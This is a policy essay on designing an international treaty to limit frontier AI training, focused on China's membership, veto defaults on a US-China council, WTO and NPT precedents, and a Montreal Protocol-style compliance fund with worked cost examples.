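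On paper, conduct-based rules improve consistency more than anything else, but consistency is also the hardest gain to maintain in practice. A published test lets outsiders compare their treatment with that of others, so a government that makes an exception for a friend has to explain it. The Montreal Protocol applied its test consistently to small and medium-sized countries that wanted to join anyway. Parties to an AI treaty would find it harder to rule that the United States or China had failed the test and then cut off its chips. If they were unwilling to do so, the rule would apply equally only to states that could not resist.

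Detection improves when a state applies, because it has to hand over registers and open its data centres. Members learn far more from these than they could from sales records. A state that does not apply reveals nothing, and one that applies dishonestly might pass if nobody checks its figures, as nobody checked the ozone data. Provisional supply would be a bad idea for AI, because a buyer could finish a large training run before the committee met. Detection also gets harder over time, because the cluster that inspectors need to find shrinks by two-thirds a year and an annual finding lags behind what the same chips can do.

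The hardest case is a state that passes the test but that suppliers still do not trust. It may have declared every chip and trained nothing above the limit, yet plan to build up its stock and leave the treaty. Evidence of past conduct cannot rule this out. For chipmaking equipment, Scher and colleagues require the Executive Council to weigh the risk of diversion or withdrawal before it agrees to a transfer. This is a sensible precaution, but it replaces the published test with a judgement of intentions, made by a council on which the buyer's main rival may have a veto. Iran's dispute with the Australia Group came from this sort of judgement, and a similar dispute over AI between Washington and Beijing would be far more bitter.

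The test for access can account for some of the distrust. The treaty could cap how many chips any state may hold beyond what it needs for declared uses, and suppliers could deliver in instalments, each conditional on a recent inspection. The draft already allows annual limits on chip production, to prevent stockpiling before a withdrawal. It also mentions chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could no longer verify compliance. If remote shutdown worked, suppliers would have much less reason to fear withdrawal and could risk serving a state they disliked.

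A switch of that kind would have to be installed in both American and Chinese data centres, under the same authority. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. Beijing treated these features as a threat when it suspected a supplier of including them, so it is unlikely to accept them in a treaty unless Washington does too.

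## China as a founding member

Beijing might accept remote shutdown switches in Chinese data centres if it had helped write the rule that put the same switches in American ones. This is the general argument for making China a founding member of the treaty, one of the states that negotiate its original text. States that join later, by accession, normally have to accept the existing rules.

A treaty's founders choose its thresholds, its definitions and the conditions for ending restrictions. They can also give themselves permanent seats on the body that runs the treaty, with a veto over its decisions. The seat and veto matter most for the charge of containment, because they would give China a share in deciding who is denied supplies. China could hardly call a denial measure a way to hold it back if nobody could apply the measure without its consent.

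Founding members can keep their privileges for decades. The UN Charter of 1945 names China as one of five permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for decades without success, and any of the five could block the change. The government in Beijing took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan only in 1971, but it gained all the powers of a founder.

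Making China a founding member is in tension with a criterion that judges states only by their conduct, because a founder is guaranteed its seat by name and keeps it however it behaves. A treaty could apply the same test for supplies to every state and still reserve seats for a few, but those few would then help judge whether they themselves had passed.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would at first give the founder's privileges only to the United States and China. The two countries make up the Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget, and appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers in other countries and supply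 auditors embedded in high-risk organisations. In return, the Council's members alone pay the regular budget.

The main reason for this design is that most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so an agreement without either would fail. Scher and colleagues also expect each government to trust only its own intelligence services, so each runs its own verification effort alongside the technical body. A small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Scher and colleagues leave open who might join the council later, but mention states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

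Two founders this large could also draw in other countries. In an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Monitoring outsiders is most burdensome at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the work. The founders would carry that burden, so smaller countries could join later with less of the monitoring to do.

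The precedents for this design are weaker than the reasons for it. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members. Their other models are the American–Soviet missile treaties, under which the two rivals inspected each other. Those treaties limited only the signatories' weapons, whereas the Council would make rules for everyone.

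A veto helps whichever side prefers the outcome when the Council fails to agree. The draft sets a different default for each kind of decision:

| Decision | Result if Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|
| Sale of chipmaking equipment to a member | No sale |
| Training run in the supervised band | The run does not start |
| Challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) | No inspection |
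| Finding that a member has broken the rules | No finding, so no collective penalty |
| Emergency change to a threshold | It lapses after thirty days |
| Amendment, including one that raises the training limit | No change |
| Protective action by one member against another | It can go ahead, and the Council cannot condemn it afterwards |

The first row favours Washington. The United States could keep blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China, and the draft also restricts research on better ways of making AI chips. China would therefore have trouble closing the hardware gap, whether by buying machines or by inventing better methods. But Beijing would gain the same power over everyone else, including a veto on ASML's sales to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. The Senate seems very unlikely to approve that.

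The last row is a problem for both. A founder can veto Council action against it, but it cannot stop the other founder from acting alone. If Washington believed that China was hiding a training run, it could impose sanctions or sabotage the data centre, then veto any finding that it had overreacted. China could do the same to the United States. A Chinese seat would protect Beijing from collective action under the treaty but leave it exposed to American power, which is what it worries about.

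As a founding member, China could negotiate these defaults. Its delegation might ask for a guaranteed schedule of equipment sales, or for a rule that bars protective action until inspectors have visited the site. If China first saw the text after the allies had signed, it could not ask for either without reopening the whole bargain.

### The case for starting without China

Belfield accepts the basic argument for including China, that states with frontier AI would be less able to undercut one another on safety if they all belonged to the same forum. But he expects an agency of American allies, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objection to the chip controls and Western fear of espionage.

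The two governments have agreed to a dialogue on AI since Belfield wrote in September 2024, so their rivalry has perhaps become a slightly smaller obstacle. The argument from China's objection to the chip controls is partly circular. One advantage Belfield sees in an allied agency is that the chip controls could encourage states to join it. But using the controls this way would give China more reason to object to both the controls and the agency.

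Espionage is the most serious obstacle. Belfield discusses it mainly in relation to a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI, where he thinks including an adversary would pose an unacceptable risk of theft. He cites Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. An inspectorate is different because China could help write and enforce limits without working in an American laboratory.

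Even so, the inspections that Scher and colleagues describe would be intrusive. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, because remote monitoring is not yet reliable. Developers would have to show the technical body all the code and data for any supervised training run. Chinese officials could work beside machines that hold the weights of the best American models. The draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices, requires their access to data to be logged, and allows lighter physical access at sites important to national security. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

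Belfield suggests that an allied project could show Beijing redacted risk assessments and test results, and he raises the possibility of a separate treaty modelled on START, the American–Soviet agreement that cut long-range nuclear weapons. He also argues that a state which cannot win a race can only accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion, which might range from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. He uses this to show that an allied project would be less alarming than a purely American one. But a club of all the main chip producers would leave China with the same three options, and would probably make the race look even less winnable.

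An allied body would be quicker to set up, because its members already share intelligence and coordinate export controls. Whether it would be safer depends largely on whether China could join later on terms it could accept.

### How China joined the World Trade Organization

China has experience of joining a major treaty system late. It was one of the 23 countries that negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, but the Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, withdrew in 1950. In 1986, Beijing asked to resume China's place. It pushed to finish the talks by the end of 1994, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) was about to replace GATT and existing GATT members would become its founding members. It missed that deadline and joined the WTO in December 2001, 15 years after applying.

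The WTO's founders negotiated their commitments with one another. A country that joins later must agree terms with the organisation, and any member can first ask it for concessions. The applicant can demand little in return because the members have already settled their own obligations. China reached a deal with the United States in November 1999 and with the European Union in May 2000, but it did not conclude the last of these deals, with Mexico, until September 2001.

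The resulting protocol applied rules to China that the founders did not apply to themselves:

- For 15 years, other members could disregard Chinese prices when deciding whether Chinese goods were unfairly cheap, and use costs in a third country instead. This usually produced higher duties.
- For 12 years, they could restrict a surge of a particular Chinese product on weaker evidence of harm than they needed against anyone else. The United States did this in 2009, when it put a 35 per cent duty on Chinese tyres.
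- The WTO reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review due by the tenth.
- China gave up export duties on everything except 84 listed products, though most members remained free to tax their exports.

The promise on export duties in China's WTO accession protocol hurt it most in the dispute over rare earths, the metals it now uses as its main response to American chip controls. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its export restrictions in 2012 and won in 2014. China argued that its duties protected the environment. The general trade rules allow that defence, but the judges held that it did not cover the extra promise in the protocol. Most founding members could lawfully have imposed the same duties.

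India is a rough comparison. It was a founder of both GATT and the WTO, and its legal ceilings on tariffs average around 50 per cent, compared with around 10 per cent for China. When each country joined explains only part of this gap, because members expected more of developing countries by the 1990s, and they saw Chinese exports as a bigger threat than Indian ones.

China joined the WTO anyway because access to world markets was worth a great deal to it, and because reformers under Premier Zhu Rongji wanted outside obligations to help them push through changes at home. Chinese exports then grew enormously. Late accession can therefore succeed when the benefits are large and the newcomer's leaders want the changes the rules require.

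Neither condition clearly holds for AI. Access to foreign chips becomes less valuable as Chinese ones improve, and no faction in Beijing is known to want foreign inspectors in China's data centres. China also has more bargaining power now, because its economy has grown from about an eighth the size of America's in 2001 to more than 60 per cent. Chinese officials spent years contesting the protocol, including when its clause on prices expired, and are unlikely to accept another like it.

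A treaty that began without China could reduce the disadvantages of joining late by fixing the terms of accession in its original text and forbidding members to add to them, as the Montreal Protocol did. The founders could also reserve a Council seat for China. China refused to join the NPT until 1992, but the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state already included it, so it entered with the same rank as the states that had written the rules. A reserved seat would give China similar standing in an AI treaty, but no say in the original text. By the time China joined, the allies might also have spent years building registries and chip designs around their own preferences.

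### Whether Beijing would want the seat

Chinese leaders have generally disliked the idea of managing the world jointly with Washington. Wen Jiabao, then premier, publicly rejected it in 2009, and when President Trump revived the label "G2" before meeting Xi in October 2025, Beijing did not adopt it. China tells developing countries that a few rich states should not dictate the rules for AI, and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai gives it a forum for that message. Joining a two-member council would fit poorly with the message, but Beijing might accept that in exchange for a veto over American training runs.

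Domestic politics may matter more than image. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year halt to the development of superintelligence, with licences for powerful models. National regulators would enforce these rules and would need enough independence from politicians to close projects and revoke licences. China has no such regulators, because its agencies answer to the Communist Party. If a treaty required this independence, China would have to change its political system or, more likely, would falsely claim that its regulators were independent.

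Local officials pose another difficulty because they gain from growth and investment, and they have protected local industry from national rules before. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. AI laboratories and data centres also bring money and prestige to a province, so officials may have a similar reason to protect them.

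One practical reason to include China in the drafting is that Chinese officials know which of their institutions work. The IAEA already inspects some civil nuclear sites in China alongside agencies under Party control, and an AI treaty could likewise rely on technical competence and outside verification instead of legal independence. It could also make central rather than provincial inspectors responsible for compliance. The risk is that drafters who know where the weak points are can also build them into the treaty.

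Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that states' incentives to join may also depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up, and puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. The suggestion takes up a short passage in a paper about how such agreements should end, and Finke does not model it. A simple model shows how the gap might affect these incentives.

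Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth nothing, and there is a one-in-four chance of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A state with probability p of winning then values the race at 75 × p. Suppose also that a treaty is worth 80 in total, because it avoids the disaster but gives up some of the gains. If the two states are equally likely to win, each values the race at 37.5 and would accept an equal share of the treaty, worth 40. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it values the race at 60 and refuses 40. The follower values the race at only 15, so a deal is still possible, but the leader must get at least three-quarters of the treaty's value.

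With these invented numbers, a treaty is still possible when the gap is wide, but the leader holds out for terms that the follower would struggle to distinguish from containment. Other assumptions matter just as much. If each side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each demands 45, and a treaty worth 80 cannot satisfy both. If both put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning values the race at only 40, so an equal split becomes acceptable again. Persuading the two governments that the danger is real may therefore do more for a fair treaty than waiting for the gap to close.

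Seven months is hard to place on this scale. The two governments would need longer than that to negotiate an agreement, which suggests near parity. But seven months could be decisive if AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially, and American officials who expect that will want to keep going.

The gap also affects how each side wants the freeze to end. A lasting freeze suits the state that is ahead when it begins, and under the draft either founder could prevent the limit from ever rising. China would therefore want to know what conditions would raise the limit. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation that the members set up at the start specifies the conditions for safe development. That would give the state that is behind more assurance than a promise to seek consensus later. Finke also proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, instead of the draft's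 12. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was building one. A short notice period would ease Beijing's fear of a permanent freeze but give Washington less time to respond if China left.

China's dependence on foreign chips gives it a reason to join, but that reason will weaken as its own chip industry grows. If chip supplies were China's only incentive to stay, it could leave the treaty within a decade. A founder's privileges, such as a veto over what American laboratories may train, would be worth at least as much to Beijing once China makes all its own chips as they would be now.

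### Chinese chips and Chinese vetoes

China's membership would do the most to widen the treaty's coverage. Without it, every denial measure creates customers for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei offered small numbers of its Ascend AI chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia in 2025, and a non-party that could not buy from Nvidia would turn to Huawei first. As a member, China would have to refuse such sales. The draft counts Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, among the clusters that members must declare, alongside Nvidia's equivalent. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

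This source of leakage is probably small for now, because China cannot yet make enough advanced chips for itself. It will grow as Chinese factories expand, so the benefit of having China in the treaty is larger in the long run than at the start. Membership would restrict China's ordinary trade. The draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, including many of the chips in cars and appliances, and members need the technical body's permission to sell them to non-members. Chinese firms sell many of these chips abroad, including to Russia.

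Smuggling should fall too. China is the main destination for diverted Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company that could buy them lawfully under monitoring would have much less reason to pay a smuggler. The drawback, from an American point of view, is that China would have many more good chips. The treaty would stop Chinese laboratories from using them for large training runs, but they could run existing models on them for any permitted purpose, including military ones.

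If China and the United States were both members, a country outside the treaty would lose access to both countries' suppliers, so the threat of denial would be far stronger. Detection would also improve, because China would have to register its chip clusters within 120 days and then admit inspectors, whereas the United States now relies on intelligence and sales records. The two countries' rival intelligence services would also watch the rest of the world, although each might look less carefully at its friends.

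The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if both Washington and Beijing agree, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory, which would make enforcement less consistent. The draft also limits each country to 20 such inspections a year and requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors.

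Founding members of the Security Council have used their vetoes to shield other states. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for tougher sanctions on North Korea after a series of missile tests. Two years later, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions, and China abstained. The United States has used its veto for decades to shield Israel. On an AI council, Beijing might protect Pakistan, and Washington might protect Gulf states whose data centres are full of American chips.

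With China as a founding member, the treaty would be stronger against a small country that hid a training run and had no powerful friend, but a founder that did the same would face no collective penalty. The main restraint on each founder would be the other's ability to find out and retaliate, as in the American–Soviet arms treaties, which worked tolerably well for long periods. The draft treaty would require a founder that left to send its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or destroy them within a year, but nobody could make the United States or China do that without a war.

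A council of allies would agree more easily on whom to punish, but its largest target, China, would be outside the treaty, with its own chip factories and a strong incentive to supply others. The two-power arrangement looks stronger for stopping dangerous training runs worldwide, provided that inspectors can enter the founders' own data centres without case-by-case consent. Reversing the default on challenge inspections would be a modest change to the text, though both governments would probably resist it.

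### The states left outside

Once China and the United States are both founders, the outsiders will be states that reject rules the two wrote. India is the most likely, along with Russia and perhaps some Gulf governments. MIRI expects outsiders to face bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials for the chip supply chain and, if they pursue prohibited research, sabotage. It cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond. During the Cold War, a state that one superpower cut off could often turn to the other, but an outsider to this treaty would have no comparable alternative.

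With China as a founding member, the treaty would be closer to joint domination than to one power containing its rival, and some members would be dominated too. Under the draft, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them. France or Brazil could suggest changes, but the Council could ignore them and then bind both countries to a text they had never accepted. Their only way out would be to withdraw, which would mean giving up their large chip clusters. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

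The chip-producing allies have particular reason to object. The Dutch government would have no vote, and it would need both Chinese and American consent before ASML could sell AI chipmaking equipment to another member. Taiwan would not be a party, yet Beijing, which claims the island, could veto decisions affecting Taiwan's largest company.

China made this complaint about nuclear treaties for years. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests in 1963, Beijing called the treaty a fraud intended to preserve their monopoly, and it later attacked the NPT in similar terms. It had a point about the NPT, which the two superpowers had largely written.

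That history offers part of the remedy. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT to an 18-nation disarmament committee. Over the following months, states without nuclear weapons won changes, including a duty to negotiate on disarmament and a 25-year limit, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty. Because the two powers had already agreed on the core terms, they could make concessions on the rest, and most of the world eventually signed.

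An AI treaty could follow the same sequence and add Council seats for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose firms the restrictions depend on. More vetoes would mean more deadlock, so the new members might have to accept votes without vetoes. India helped negotiate the NPT, then refused to sign it and built nuclear weapons. It would probably be no more willing to sign an AI treaty that invited its amendments but gave vetoes only to the United States and China.

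## A fund that pays states to comply

India never signed the NPT, but in 1992 it joined the Montreal Protocol, another treaty whose richest members had settled the main terms before it arrived. Money was part of the reason. In June 1990 the protocol's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries incur by giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI treaty could include a similar fund. Its members would then be offering outsiders money as well as refusing them chips, and a government that only wanted to hold others back would have little reason to pay for their compliance.

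### Who pays and who receives

A developing country qualifies under UNEP's *Article 5* if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the original CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) when it joined, or at any time before 1999. The test therefore depends on consumption as well as poverty. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were on the first list of donors, although the drafters classed them as developing countries. Countries that qualify also get ten more years than rich countries to meet the limits.

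Other members pay in proportion to their UN dues, and no country pays more than a quarter of the total. The scale in UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) split a first budget of $160 million, for 1991 to 1993, equally across the three years. The United States owed $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million. UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up the Fund, required this money to be additional to existing aid. Donors could meet up to a fifth of their share by helping a country directly.

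A recipient government draws up a country programme, which records how much of each chemical its industries use and how the government plans to end that use. An international agency then helps turn the programme into projects. In the early years the UN Development Programme studied feasibility, the World Bank managed investments, and UNEP handled training and information exchange. Projects costing more than $500,000 went to an Executive Committee of seven recipients and seven donors, where neither group could outvote the other. The fund could not spend money in a country without its government's consent.

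### The extra $80 million

The London agreement allowed members to add up to $80 million to the first budget "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The drafters did not name these countries, but delegates knew which ones they meant. UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, told the meeting that two of the newly industrialising states still outside the treaty had over a third of the world's population. Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

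China announced in June 1991 that it would accede, and the parties raised the budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. After India followed in 1992, they added the remaining $40 million. Smaller countries joined too, with 17 states acceding in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

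The timing suggests that the offer worked, but $80 million over three years came to about four cents for each person in China and India, so neither government can have joined for that sum alone. They also had ten years' grace and could expect larger budgets later, and the export ban on non-parties was due to begin in 1993. One non-party complained in London that the Fund was only temporary and that nobody had guaranteed the transfer of technology, but said it would seriously consider joining. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits much of the treaty's success to the bargain over the Fund and substitute technologies, though he does not think other treaties can simply copy it.

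### Pricing a conversion

The parties agreed on a list of costs that the Fund could cover. They included converting a factory, retiring equipment early, buying patents, retraining workers and paying more for raw materials during a transition period. Savings count against the grant, and the country has to choose the most cost-effective option. In simplified form:

grant = s × (C + R − S)

C is the one-off cost of converting, R is the extra running cost during the transition, S is the saving, and s is the share of the company in eligible ownership. Suppose a refrigerator maker spends $600,000 on new equipment and an extra $100,000 a year on its new coolant for two years, but saves $50,000 by wasting less. The incremental cost is $750,000. If a foreign multinational owns 40 per cent of the company, the Fund might pay 60 per cent of that cost, or $450,000.

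The ownership rule comes from UNEP's *Report by the Chairman of the Executive Committee* (1992). The committee refused to pay for wholly owned subsidiaries of multinationals, or for factories in free zones that exported everything they made. It also excluded companies wholly owned by non-parties, so staying outside the treaty cost a state's investors money even when their factories were in member countries.

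By October 1992 the committee had approved 60 projects worth $39.7 million, which it expected to eliminate the use of 31,673 tonnes of chemicals a year. The average cost was about $1,250 per tonne of yearly use eliminated. Aerosol projects cost about $635 a tonne, refrigeration about $2,570 and solvents about $6,700. After allowing for differences in how much damage each chemical does, the committee could use such figures to compare projects and fund the cheapest first.

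The committee later tied payments more closely to results. Under its multi-year agreements, a government promises to keep national consumption or production under a ceiling that falls each year. Independent verifiers check the figures before the committee releases the next instalment, and the committee can deduct a set amount for each tonne over the ceiling. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production in stages. Because payment under these agreements depended on total national output, a country could not collect money for closing one plant while expanding another.

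### What the money achieved

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives totals for 1991 to 2025. Donors pledged $5.14 billion, the committee approved $4.49 billion, and the Fund paid out $3.90 billion. The projects it financed ended the use and production of 510,094 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, a measure that weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone compared with the same mass of CFC-11. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons. The tonnage does not isolate the Fund's effect, because the trade restrictions also pushed countries to convert and substitutes became cheaper.

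ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012), an independent review, found that completed projects had slightly exceeded their targets and cost slightly less than planned. It also found that every developing country that had reported its 2010 consumption had met that year's deadline for ending CFC use. However, projects took 31 months on average instead of the planned 20. The consultants thought that verification had helped, but that verifiers had too little access to data on the ground.

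That weakness mattered more than it seemed in 2012. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to Shandong and Hebei provinces in China. China had taken the Fund's money to shut its CFC industry, and verifiers had confirmed the closures. The new emissions seem to have come from small illegal producers rather than the plants the Fund had paid to close. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

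The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring, which could help catch the next case sooner. AI inspectors would have no equivalent, because illegal CFCs escape into air that anyone can sample, while a secret training run may show up only in electricity use, purchases or leaks from staff. An AI fund that paid for declared sites would still need another way to look for undeclared ones.

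### When the money does not arrive

Developing countries secured another protection in London. Paragraph 5 of Article 5 makes their capacity to comply depend on the money and technology that rich members have promised. Under paragraph 6, a country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because the help was inadequate. Members must consider the matter at their next meeting. Until then, or for longer if they so decide, paragraph 7 stops them from using the non-compliance procedure against that country.

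Donors fell behind on their payments from the start, which gave recipients grounds for complaint. By October 1992 the Fund had received $39.4 million of the $53.3 million due for 1991, and just under half of the $73.3 million due for 1992. Sharma (1995) wrote in *The phase continues* that India had received just over $10 million, against an expected $2 billion. India's estimate may have been too high, but the gap was far too large to be only an accounting difference.

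Budgets grew after that, and the Multilateral Fund lists $965 million for 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, and allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that only $360 million of it is new money. The treaty's own economic panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for those years, as reported in allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. Even the lowest estimate is more than three-quarters higher than the budget.

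The clause weakens enforcement because a recipient can cite a donor's failure to pay as a defence. It also helps make the treaty acceptable to poorer states, which would otherwise have fixed duties in return for promises that a foreign parliament could cancel. For ozone, weaker enforcement does limited damage because, although an extra year of refrigerant use is harmful, members can still correct the problem at their next meeting.

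If an AI treaty suspended a state's duties for a year, the state could complete a forbidden training run in that time. The drafters could avoid this by separating the duties that cost money from those that do not. A state needs staff and equipment to register chips, move them to declared sites and receive inspectors, so it could fairly cite a shortage of funds if it fell behind. The suspension clause should excuse delays in these duties. A state needs no funding to refrain from training a model above the limit, so that ban should stay in force.

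Late payment would also harm detection, because the Fund's money pays for the officials who report. ICF International found that support for national institutions was the most effective kind of project apart from investment. If donors failed to fund a register of AI chips, they would lose information they need themselves.

In return, the treaty's members gain a milder penalty. They might hesitate to cut off a state's chips over a missing report, since the state could end up withdrawing from the treaty. Withholding an instalment until the report arrives is much easier. But this is a weak penalty for a rich state, and members can't use it against a state that takes no money.

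### Costs that an AI fund could count

An AI fund would work best for compliance costs that can be invoiced. Governments would have to write new laws, train inspectors, mark and register chips, install monitoring equipment and bring small clusters together. Belfield adds usage reports and a technical check in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing else about the work, which should make the check easier for companies to accept.

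The fund's cost would depend heavily on the treaty's training compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that thresholds in proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest would cover many universities and small companies, while the highest would cover only a few large developers. The paper also notes that tests of AI models cannot yet certify that a system is safe, so a fund could pay for verified monitoring but could not sensibly promise a bonus for each safe model.

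If thresholds fall over time, as they may under the MIRI draft, the fund would receive repeat claims, because a cluster that needed no monitoring one year might need it the next. The ozone treaty faced a similar problem. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do heat the planet, and a later amendment restricted those too. UNEP documents show that companies that had already converted to HFCs can qualify for money to convert again. An AI fund would have to budget for repeat claims from the start.

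### A grant for 5,000 chips

Suppose a state with 5,000 H100-equivalents joins a treaty like the MIRI draft, and all of these chips must come under monitoring. About 4,000 are already in one data centre, and the other 1,000 are scattered among universities and companies. The draft puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the state's chips are worth roughly $156 million (5,000 ÷ 16 × $500,000). The figures below are invented, but the calculation follows the Montreal method of counting extra costs and deducting savings.

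| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and sensors | $300 a chip, once | $1.5 million |
| Moving the scattered chips | 1,000 chips at $2,000 each, once | $2.0 million |
| Resident inspectors | 10 people at $200,000 | $2.0 million a year |
| Officials who keep the register | 5 people at $60,000 | $0.3 million a year |
| Upkeep of monitoring equipment | 20 per cent of its price | $0.3 million a year |
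| Chip time lost to inspections | 1 per cent of all hours, at $2 per chip-hour | $0.9 million a year |
| Saving from running fewer sites | Less staff and electricity | −$0.5 million a year |

The one-off costs are $3.5 million and the yearly costs are $3.0 million. Over three years, the length of a Montreal budget, the grant would be $3.5 million + 3 × $3.0 million = $12.5 million, or 8 per cent of the value of the chips. If a company from an excluded state owned a quarter of the chips, the Montreal ownership rule would reduce the grant to about $9.4 million.

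Other assumptions would change the grant a good deal. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China pay the treaty's regular budget, so they might pay the inspectors directly, which would cut the grant to $6.5 million. But if inspections took up 5 per cent of the data centre's chip time instead of 1 per cent, the grant would rise to about $23 million. An agency would have to measure the lost time, since the owner would have good reason to exaggerate it.

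At $2,500 a chip, a fund covering a million H100-equivalents would need $2.5 billion over three years, more than twice the Multilateral Fund's largest budget. Larger sites would probably cost less per chip to monitor, and even the full amount would be a modest expense for states whose companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

A $12.5 million grant would remove an obstacle to joining, but it would add little to the loss a state suffers by staying out. A government that risked losing access to $156 million of chips would worry far more about the chips than about the grant. A fund would mostly help by bringing in states that were willing to join but short of money or trained staff.

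### The capability that has no price

The treaty would also permanently bar the same state from using its chips for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a loss that would not appear on any invoice. At the half capacity that the draft assumes, its 5,000 chips would reach that limit in a little over two days and could match the training run behind GPT-4 in about seven weeks.

Renting the chips for those seven weeks would cost about $11 million at the price assumed above, but that figure doesn't measure the value of the result. The model might turn out worse than one that anybody can download, in which case the state would lose nothing by forgoing it. Or the effort might train a generation of engineers and start an industry. An accountant couldn't determine which would have happened, and the government demanding the most money would probably make the most ambitious claims about its plans.

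Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A state that agreed not to attempt one would save a great deal of money. The Montreal formula deducts savings, so the state's incremental cost could be negative, and it would then receive no grant for lost capability. The accounting would be correct, but a finance minister would struggle to defend it to colleagues who believed they had given up their country's future.

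Ozone negotiators avoided this problem because chemical companies could supply substitutes, so a converted factory could still make working refrigerators. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is a training method that reaches the same capability with less computing. But the MIRI draft restricts research into such methods, so a fund has no safe replacement to buy. A state might accept the use of other countries' models instead, but that would require guaranteed access as well as a grant.

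### Paying in computing, models and training

Benefit sharing offers states something without calculating their losses. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper by Claire Dennis and co-authors, describes three ways to do it. States or companies could share resources such as computing power and data, widen access to finished AI systems, or transfer some of the money earned from AI. The paper also gives three motives: supporting inclusive growth, helping poorer countries determine their own technological future, and pursuing geopolitical aims such as stronger partnerships.

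A fund's motives affect which countries receive aid and what kind they get. A fund for growth would favour the poorest countries, most of which have few chips to monitor and would receive almost nothing under an incremental-cost rule. A fund for technological self-determination would offer engineers and computing power rather than subscriptions to an American or Chinese model. A donor seeking partners would give most to countries it wanted on its side, and Beijing could reasonably call that containment by other means. Sharing computing power also conflicts with denial more directly than giving money does, because the extra chips might be used for training that a treaty limits. Money is harder to trace, but it takes longer to turn into a data centre.

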